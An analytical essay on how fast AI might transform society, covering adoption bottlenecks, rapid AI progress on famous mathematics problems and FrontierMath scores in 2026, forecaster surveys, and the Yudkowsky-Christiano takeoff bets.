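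The AI Futures Project answers that courts and hospital committees are the most cautious adopters, and that the most eager ones will determine how fast things change. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Both sides can be right about medicine, because a doctor can start checking treatment plans with a chatbot in an afternoon, but that doesn't give the hospital more beds or nurses.

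They also disagree about self-driving cars. Developers needed more than two decades to make them work, partly because they could not safely put many cars on the road until the cars drove better. The AI Futures Project points out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, and argues that progress was slow because AI learned inefficiently from experience. That is a strong point about learning to drive, but the public must still accept cars that drive well. Kapoor and colleagues note that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

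In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the three groups that matter most are the AI laboratories, the government and the military, so its main argument doesn't require the whole of society to adopt AI quickly. The laboratories face little regulation and know how to use their own models. Once they have superintelligence, they could use it to get past other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. The project accepts that robots and refitted factories face more barriers. Its scenario also requires the intelligence explosion to happen first, and the evidence so far doesn't settle whether it will.

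### Slow change can still be a change in kind

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's view of speed. It says they are probably "closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that slow adoption reveals something about institutions and very little about the technology. Earlier inventions helped people act on their ideas, whereas AI can supply the ideas, so even a slow transformation could be different in kind from any before it. The essay also treats smartphones and social media, which spread within years, as better comparisons than electricity.

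*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also questions whether "normal" is the right word, since Narayanan seems to expect a gradual path to something very much like AGI over the next few decades. These are fair criticisms of the word, but they don't support the idea of a sudden leap. A civilisation could change in kind gradually, becoming unrecognisable over forty years.

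Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, argues that society is unlikely to change slowly once it has transformative AI. He was writing to animal-welfare campaigners, some of whom expect AGI to make cultivated meat cheap while farming lobbies keep it illegal. Dickens replies that an AGI would be better than people at campaigning and law as well as biology, and that assuming institutions will stay the same is itself a prediction. He thinks nearly everything will change unless AI progress stops.

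A commenter suggested the simpler obstacle that people may not want cultivated meat even if it is cheap and legal. Another pointed out that a future with immensely powerful pocket computers but no human spaceflight beyond the Moon would have confused somebody in 1965. Both comments make Dickens's choice between two extremes less convincing. An AGI might change people's tastes, but only if it had that goal and the people who controlled it allowed it.

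In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. He still thinks no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everybody out of work. So we can use the history of steam and electricity to estimate how quickly society absorbs a familiar kind of technology, but not to determine whether AI will remain one.

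### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, predicts that AI will more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

One argument starts from research effort, which has historically limited technological progress. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The work that AI systems can do grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. AI contributes little at first, but once it contributes as much as human researchers do, total research effort will grow far faster than it ever has.

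They calculate that total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress. A rough check gives a similar figure. If research effort grows 4% a year, which keeps progress steady as ideas get harder to find, it rises about 50-fold in a century. Making the same discoveries ten times as quickly takes at least ten times as much effort at each stage, so by the end of the decade effort must be about 500 times its starting level.

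"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" includes a conservative scenario in which AI doesn't speed up its own improvement and the largest training runs stop growing. AI research effort still rises fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which in the paper's model is enough for more than three centuries of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the paper raises the increase in effort needed for one century of progress to 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the increase in the conservative scenario.

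But this allowance assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If some experiments simply take a fixed time, Amdahl's law sets a ceiling that no amount of thinking can raise. (The same disagreement arose over AI researchers and their computers.)

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think the limit on the speed of change is high. AIs could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. They could reuse old data, or simulate materials, robots and the effects of drugs. People would also have a strong reason to build more laboratories, because each one would be far more productive.

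They also point out that overall progress is an average, so there could be a century of progress even if medicine stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects advanced enough. This makes their forecast more plausible but less informative about daily life. If ten fields count equally, a thousand years of progress in one and none in the other nine averages out at a century, and whether that amounted to a leap for civilisation would depend on the field.

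### Factories that build factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect physical production to accelerate, in what they call an industrial explosion. So far, adding machines has required adding people to work with them, which has limited growth. If AI and dexterous robots could do nearly all skilled work, they could mine materials and build more robots, factories and power stations, making each round of building larger than the last.

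This process would start slowly, because people would have to help build the first robots, and the robots would have to become cheap, as solar panels have. The price of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while total installed capacity has risen more than 100,000-fold, so each doubling of capacity has cut the price by about 27% on average. If robots followed the same pattern, manufacturers would have to build about 150 times as many robots as exist now to cut the price to a tenth. A rich economy with strong demand for robots could do that within years, but not immediately.

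Even a technological explosion that took a decade would be hard to govern. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years, so that a government elected for four years would face forty years of change. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. People first walk on the Moon in mid-1929.

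Slow human thinking delays events in Narayanan and Kapoor's account but not in this one. The difference depends largely on whether people must agree to a change before it takes effect. A new drug or a new way of running a hospital needs the agreement of many people, so their slowness delays it. A rival country's weapon doesn't need the agreement of the people it threatens. Harmful uses may therefore arrive with less delay than helpful ones.

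### Years of progress per year

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes a single scale for comparing these views. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. The scale is the number of years of progress, at the average pace of roughly the past two decades, that those fields would then make in each calendar year.

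| View | What would follow |
|---|---|
| No takeoff | About one year of progress per calendar year, or modestly more |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Ten or more years per calendar year, averaged over a decade and over all fields |
| "Slow" takeoff | An unrecognisable world within years, as AI and robots take over the production of chips and machines |
| "Fast" takeoff | Little physical change for some months, then centuries of progress within months, weeks or days |

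Except for MacAskill and Moorhouse's, the rows are Cotra's sketches of what different camps believe, not survey results. She suspects that among people who do not worry about extinction, many now expect AGI within a few years but no takeoff after it. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder version in mind.

By Amdahl's law, if thinking takes up half the time in physical research, making it instantaneous would only double the pace of progress. Making ten years of progress in one calendar year would require thinking to take up at least 90% of the time, unless AI also shortens the rest. The case for a fast takeoff therefore depends on an AI that can skip most experiments or run them much faster than people can.

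The speed of this change also determines how much a short lead in AI is worth. If physical technology made ten years of progress per year, a project six months ahead in AI would end up five years ahead in physical technology. In the fast takeoff, it would perhaps end up centuries ahead.

Cotra's scale is better than a list of AI test scores for judging how much civilisation has changed, but it doesn't measure changes in everyday life. A battery forty years ahead of its time changes little until factories make it and people buy the cars that use it.

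### Half a million lines in eleven days

Software is the best place to look for a fast effect because it needs few physical steps. In 2026 Jarred Sumner had many copies of Anthropic's Claude translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from about 535,000 lines of the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job took 11 days with one engineer in charge. He estimated that a small team would have needed a full year, which would make the translation over 30 times as fast in calendar time.

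The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how the agents translated Bun's code into Rust in about two days, with two reviews of each change to find faults. At first none of the code would compile into a working program. Claude then fixed about 1,600 errors in roughly 12 hours. Translating the code and fixing these errors took less than a quarter of the 11 days, so doing both instantly would have made the whole job only about 1.3 times as fast.

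Anthropic put the new version into its Claude Code product in June. According to Willison (2026), the program started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". The computation would have cost around $165,000 at public prices.

A good translation should leave users with a program that works as before, so the lack of attention is not a fair sign of failure. But the number of lines doesn't measure how much users gained or how easy the code will be to maintain. Translation also suits AI unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one must do. Sumner works at Anthropic and used a model that the company had not yet released, so most firms could not have done the same at the time.

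In a September note, Narayanan wrote that AI had come to write nearly all the code at many software companies, but that they released products only moderately faster and it remained unclear how much their users had benefited. Amdahl's law makes the modest speedup unsurprising. If writing code had taken 30% of the time from idea to finished product, making it instantaneous would make the whole process only about 1.4 times as fast.

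Narayanan expects the same in most office work, with AI taking over any task that people can specify and people doing the hard-to-define work between tasks. He adds that the software precedent doesn't guarantee this. A better AI might learn to do the work in between too, and then the last human steps could disappear fairly quickly.

### What the adoption figures miss

Business as a whole has changed much more slowly than the Bun project. A quarter of American firms use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and use is rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is over 60%. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and that this share had not grown.

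If AI had already transformed business, these numbers should be higher. But each leaves out a lot. A count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a company with 100,000 employees, and a firm that occasionally asks a chatbot for help the same weight as one that has rebuilt its whole operation around AI.

The profit figure shows only whether there was an effect, so it would stay flat even if the effect doubled at every company that already reported one. Some benefits may also go to customers instead of adding to profit. If AI cuts costs for every firm in a competitive industry, the firms may have to lower their prices and pass on most of the gain. But this can't explain the whole result, since few industries are so competitive that nobody profits from adopting a useful technology first.

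Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but the technology accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was at most 0.9%, which implies that AI made people about 25% more productive during the hours they used it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the survey left out AI that runs inside companies' own software and probably missed the heaviest users. The AI Futures Project adds that time spent is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only minutes a week on Amazon. The 2024 figures are also dated, given how quickly AI changes. An agent that works all night unsupervised takes up almost none of an employee's hours, so time spent becomes a less useful measure as AI improves.

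These numbers show that most firms had not reorganised around AI by late 2026, but they can't show how quickly firms would do so for a much better system. Current systems still need people to check their work, and a firm's owner may reasonably wait for one that doesn't.

### Is an intelligence explosion the right thing to argue about?

The economist Noah Smith wrote on his blog Noahpinion in 2026 that superhuman AI was already here and yet "the world remains much the same", with people still commuting, working at computers and collecting their pay. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) similarly calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and says it has given most people few tangible new goods.

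Besides bottlenecks, Smith discusses another explanation: intelligence itself may have diminishing returns. The AI researcher François Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, which eventually makes almost no difference. In chaotic systems, tiny measurement errors grow into huge prediction errors, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't predict far ahead. On this view, superintelligence might never be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs.

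Smith thinks AI could still transform the economy without being much cleverer than a person. A country can build more data centres and robots whenever it chooses to invest in them, but it can't quickly raise more people. AI might also learn patterns that are too complicated for any person to state as a law, as it has with human language.

Smith's third route deals directly with one bottleneck, the dispersed knowledge that Hayek described. The German company Zeiss makes exceptionally precise mirrors for chipmaking machines, but no single employee knows how to make them, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread among the staff. Like Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Smith thinks AI could collect such knowledge from recordings and sensors. It could then test improvements quickly, which would help other manufacturers catch up. They would still have to install the equipment, persuade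 workers to wear it and make many imperfect mirrors.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about whether AI is about to start improving itself and whether companies should slow down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the discussion people should be having.

His doubt is well founded where the new capability can take effect only through hospitals, building sites and legislatures. An intelligence explosion would do little to speed those up unless the AI could also change how they work, and much could change without an explosion. In those areas, asking how to redesign the slow steps, as Kapoor and colleagues do, seems more useful than asking when AI will start to improve itself.

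A new method of breaking into computers can work on the day an AI finds it, but defenders have to install the fix in thousands of organisations, some of which will take months. If AI improved slowly, most organisations would have time to prepare before the next method appeared. In an intelligence explosion, several new methods might appear before they had finished installing the first fix.

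## Did mathematics go through a jump in 2026?

If AI can transform any field almost at once, mathematics is a likely candidate, because its progress doesn't depend on factories, laboratories, clinical trials or legislatures. A proof is also correct whether or not anybody adopts it.

In April 2026 AI was useful to mathematicians, but no single result was a "world-beating breakthrough", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). At the start of December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months.

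### Thirty-two problems in six months

Djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, which makes it harder for an AI company to inflate the count by solving obscure ones. The 32 results were more than mathematicians produced from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Some of the recent solutions came from AI alone and others from people with heavy AI assistance.

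The 32 results took half a year. They would have taken eight years at the record rate and more than 34 at the average rate from 1992 to 2025. That makes the discontinuity 7.5 years measured against the record rate, or more than 33.5 measured against the average. The average is the fairer comparison, because a record year is above the trend by definition. By that measure, the count passes the ten-year threshold AI Impacts used for counting jumps, but falls well short of the century it required for a "large" one.

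However, a discontinuity is supposed to be a single advance, and these results came from several models over half a year. If they had arrived evenly, and the total for 1992 to 2025 was just below 32, each month would have brought about six years' worth of progress, and no single month would have passed the test. It seems more accurate to say that the rate of solving problems rose to about 70 times the old average than that mathematics jumped on a particular day.

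The rate on this list can't stay this high for long, because at most 68 of the hundred problems remain. At the same pace, they would run out in about 13 months.

### What AI proved

The results grew in importance over several months. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture. On a Sunday afternoon in July, an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning in London, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

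In September, OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Guillen (2026) notes in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that the result is for a fluid with an outside force acting on it. The official problem for the million-dollar Millennium Prize allows such a force.

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once. One concerned the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which says that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, lie on one vertical line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had known since 1896 that no zeros lie on or to the right of the line at 1, but they had never moved that boundary left by any fixed amount. OpenAI's model moved it to 7/8, as 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026) explains. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an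 Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis, which puts the boundary at 1/2.

The discontinuity has no finite size by this measure, because there was zero measured progress in the previous 130 years. The same problem arose with the first Xootr scooter. Yet the two results were more than six weeks apart, so the first gave anyone following the subject that much notice that something remarkable was happening.

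Between those dates, on 18 October, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) describes the work. The proof implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only the year before.

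### A test with wrong answers

Test scores give a more continuous picture of the same period. Epoch AI's FrontierMath has hundreds of original problems with known answers. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. OpenAI supports the project, though an Anthropic model has the best mid-2026 scores in this table.

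| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best at launch | Under 2% | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | – |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | Under 10% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 52% | – |
| Mid-2026, corrected test | GPT-5.5 | – | About 75% |
| Mid-2026, corrected test | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |

Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives GPT-5's score. *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) gives GPT-5.5's first score. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports the figures for Opus 4.5 and the corrected test.

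Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 during the few months in which the best score appeared to jump from 52% to 87%. In May it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The June revision fixed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

If a third of the problems had wrong answers, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. GPT-5, which scored 29%, would then have solved about 44% of the sound problems, and GPT-5.5, which scored 52%, would have solved about 78%. The corrected series is 44%, 78% and 87%, which is a fast rise without a leap at the end. This correction is rough because it assumes that the errors were spread evenly and that the models earned nothing on faulty problems. But most of the apparent jump between April and the summer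 probably came from fixing the test.

The errors also made AI look more limited than it was. When GPT-5 had 32 attempts at each problem instead of one, its score rose only from 29% to 46%, and each doubling of attempts helped less than the last. Errors in the answer key accounted for part of this apparent limit on the model's ability.

In September, GPT-6 Astra solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports. The best score on the benchmark had reached 94% by that month, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

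### One threshold or many?

A steady rise in ability could explain the sudden wave of proofs, because one false step makes a proof invalid. For a fifty-step proof, raising the accuracy of each step from 95% to 99% raises the chance that the whole proof is correct from about 8% to about 61%. The strict scoring rule in the dispute over emergent abilities has a similar effect, because it gives no credit for a partly correct answer.

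But the problems did not all become solvable at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 major open problems and got 372 results. Of these, 63% were full solutions and another 27% were proofs of special cases, so the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. This looks like the earlier table with scattered thresholds, in which tasks become feasible one after another as ability grows. In 2026 the models passed many thresholds in a short time, including those of some very famous problems.

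Some of the jump in results also came from a sudden increase in effort, since no group of mathematicians could have worked seriously on 4,000 major problems in one project. Publishing hundreds of results on one day made the jump look more abrupt.

### Why failure was cheap

OpenAI could afford so many failures because each attempt cost little. Leech and colleagues estimate that a result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per complete solution.

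Checking the results also took little effort. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, and 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. Lean can't verify that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so someone still has to read the statement, but that is far quicker than checking a hundred pages of argument.

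Few fields have anything comparable. A chemist, for example, can't verify a new drug with software alone. So the experience of mathematics carries over most easily to work where a computer can check the result, such as making a program run faster.

### Patel's case that AI research is next

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research is such a field. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was an important reason he changed his forecast.

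Patel considers an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes that there is very little evidence that current AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and he thinks the ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a proof is often valuable mainly for the theory it leads to. AI companies want models that train more efficiently or perform better, and are willing to use a method that nobody can explain. Answering thousands of narrow questions would therefore be worth far more to them than to mathematicians.

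He also thinks the strengths AI has shown in mathematics, persistence and connecting ideas from different fields, are useful in AI research. His example is the transformer, the design that language models use. Researchers already knew many of the relevant ideas before the 2017 paper that introduced it, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have invented it two years earlier.

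Mathematicians' reactions to the October release support this description of AI's strengths. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart".

Patel may concede too much when he says that AI's progress has favoured tasks such as finding counterexamples, which can be easier to check than general proofs. Counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's 372 results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

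### The case against

The best reason to doubt Patel's conclusion is that testing an idea in AI research costs much more than checking a proof, and the test can give the wrong answer. If each of 4,000 ideas needed a $100,000 training run, testing them all would cost $400 million, at least a hundred times the estimated cost of OpenAI's mathematics project.

Suppose also that 40 of those ideas really help, and that random variation makes 5% of the useless ones look helpful. The company would find its 40 good ideas along with 198 bad ones, so about five in six apparent discoveries would be false. It could test the 238 again and reduce the false ones to about ten. But unlike a Lean proof, which needs no further test once it has been checked, an idea that works reliably in a small model may still fail in a large one, and finding out requires a large, expensive run.

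Patel could reply that many useful experiments cost much less than $100,000, and that AI can learn which ones are worth running. The doubled pace at Anthropic shows that AI already helps a lot. But AI models contributed little to the contest to train a small language model quickly, even though it has a clear score and cheap tests, much as mathematics does. People wouldn't have achieved much for the same money either, but the result suggests that a measurable goal isn't enough to bring a wave of discoveries.

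I expect AI research to follow mathematics partway, with rapid gains where small experiments give reliable answers and slower gains where only a huge training run can settle the question.

### Has anything changed outside mathematics?

Three days after the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results. One result was a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which is used throughout signal processing. For a billion numbers, all else equal, the new method would save less than a thousandth of a second in a computation lasting a year.

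Aaronson still expects practical uses to follow once people understand the new ideas, or let AI understand and apply them. Understanding could become the next bottleneck. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines, but does not predict, a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics and yet mathematical progress stalls. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) follows the mathematician Bill Thurston in arguing that the real product of mathematics is understanding. By that standard, the number of solved problems is like the size of a ship, a single feature that can jump while overall value grows much more slowly.

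The profession is already changing. The organisers of FOCS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have asked researchers how it should adapt. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their field instead of asking what will happen to it.

Cryptography is probably where new mathematics could soonest affect people outside mathematics, because the security of payments and private messages depends on certain problems being hard to solve. Aaronson said when introducing Braverman's essay on 4 December that the "AI cryptocalypse" had calmed down "for maybe a day or two".

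## How have forecasters and researchers judged the claim?

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Katja Grace and her colleagues, reports a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers. Some of the questions were about the period after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that, within two years of that point, machines would be vastly better than people at all professions, and a 20% chance that the world's technology would improve explosively. The median chance of explosive improvement within thirty years was 80%. The typical researcher therefore expected enormous change, but probably not a sudden leap.

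Grace and her colleagues also asked directly about the intelligence explosion in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They described an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In each round, roughly half of the respondents thought there was at least an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. But respondents could agree with it and still expect progress to come in small steps, so their answers measure belief in acceleration more than in a sudden jump.

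Researchers' dates for advanced AI moved much more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares the last two rounds. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is hard to reconcile with an explosion. If machines could do every task better than people, and technology then advanced ten times as fast, replacing the last human workers should not take most of a century. Some respondents may have expected people to keep certain jobs by choice. Rewording a question about the same milestone can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so many researchers probably had no settled view of what would follow AGI. They answered in 2023, before reasoning models existed.

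### No track record to check

Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasting methods for RAND, an American research organisation. Language models drafted most of the review, which the researchers directed, checked and revised. It covers surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power. Forecasts from all three moved towards earlier dates for AGI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, the expected wait fell from about 50 years to about five.

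Sarma and colleagues think the agreement between independent methods strengthens the case for earlier dates. That seems only partly right, because the methods are not fully independent. People who bet in these markets read the surveys and the models, and the people who build the models follow the markets. Nobody can yet check how accurately any of the methods predicts AGI, because AGI does not exist yet.

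They advise using forecasts as a planner uses a war scenario, preparing for what is plausible and serious without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also suggest observable triggers for revising a plan, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. To catch a sudden change, they want monitoring that can detect a break in a trend instead of only projecting it forward.

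### What the disagreement is about

Different definitions of AGI explain part of the disagreement, but Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the cause by using language models to split the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. The study then compared optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met.

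On existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments and classified the conclusions as contradictory in 82% of them. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and seldom about current facts or whether extinction would be bad. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, are a typical pair. They differ over how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread so quickly through the industry that nobody gains a lasting decisive advantage.

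Speakers stated nearly all their forecasts openly but left about a third of their causal claims unspoken. So two people may argue about a date when they really disagree, without saying so, about whether AI research can speed itself up. The study is limited because podcast guests are not a random sample and the models had to infer the missing premises. It also concerns risk in general, not the idea of a sudden leap.

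In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the disagreement to people's views of history. They say that those who expect AGI to transform society tend to see technology as one long acceleration. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, accepts that progress in each technology eventually levels off, but argues that another technology always takes over and improves faster. The historian Henry Adams proposed an earlier version of this idea in the 1900s. He started from the rate at which coal production doubled, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

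Adams is a good warning against extending curves without knowing what drives them. But Fisher and Severini go too far in treating the dispute as mainly philosophical. In November 2026, METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled led several well-known forecasters to change their dates within two weeks, which they would not have done if their views had rested only on a philosophy of history.

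### Two forecasters who could hardly find a bet

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn their disagreement about takeoff into predictions. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), they first argue over an essay by Christiano and then look for something to bet on.

Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful in one field after another. Once its output matched people's, its impact would take about a year to double, not a few weeks. At some point AI would make the whole field of AI research twice as productive. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. By then companies would have invested trillions of dollars, so nobody could win by stumbling on an approach everyone else had neglected.

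Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought the fatal system would probably be a strange prototype at the edge of a crowded field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was at the edge of the transport industry. Earlier systems might have 95% of its technology but less than 10% of its effect. He compared the threshold for this jump in effect to the one in a nuclear reactor, as he had in 2013.

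Most of the obvious ways to test these two views against each other failed. Christiano thought that if a world-ending AI could appear suddenly, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly too. Yudkowsky disagreed because he thought regulation would stop most AI from earning that much. He said that designing a vaccine already took only a day and that bureaucracy caused the rest of the delay. His most distinctive predictions also concerned the last moments before the end of the world, too late to settle a bet. Christiano offered to bet that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before then. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like Christiano's forecast coming true, but he could win the bet only if the world ended first, and he would not be alive to collect.

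They did leave a few predictions that people can now check. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, would quickly reach revenue of less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Starting from $10 million in 2022, that would give about $160 million in 2026. By April 2026 Anthropic's programming tool alone, released only in 2025, was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year, more than 15 times as much, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Yudkowsky had proposed that he should win if the income looked "jumpier" than a smooth exponential, but they never agreed how to measure that, and one product's sales will nearly always look jumpier than a whole industry's.

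Christiano also expected competitors to reduce the chipmaker Nvidia's large profit margin, and its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Instead, Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. This is slight evidence against his view, which relies on competition to stop anyone getting far ahead.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one clear-cut disagreement, which was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in 2022. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI could win gold at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI could solve the hardest problem, which he expected to be too hard for AI even in years when the others were easy.

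In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad, solving five of the six problems and missing the hardest. According to Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

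The result should not change anyone's opinion of the two men very much. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result doubles the weight an observer should put on his judgement relative to Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's relative weight would have risen by only about 10%, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Both had thought a gold unlikely, and neither had studied the question for more than a few hours. Some readers had given higher odds than either man, including one who gave 30%.

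Christiano had also written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on bursts of engineering effort than on the steady growth of models. Yet he thought the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had worked on proving theorems by machine and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. A Google DeepMind system had already reached the silver standard in 2024, one point short of gold.

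### Does a surprise show that there was a jump?

Suppose a forecaster expects some measure of AI to double every year, and checks the forecast only after four years.

| Year | Forecast | Steady but faster growth | One jump in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 40 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 80 |

The forecast is about five times too low in both cases, but only the last column contains a jump. In the middle column, the forecaster had the wrong growth rate. Telling the two apart requires the readings in between, because a wrong growth rate makes the forecast miss by more each year, while a jump causes one large miss and then growth continues at the old rate.

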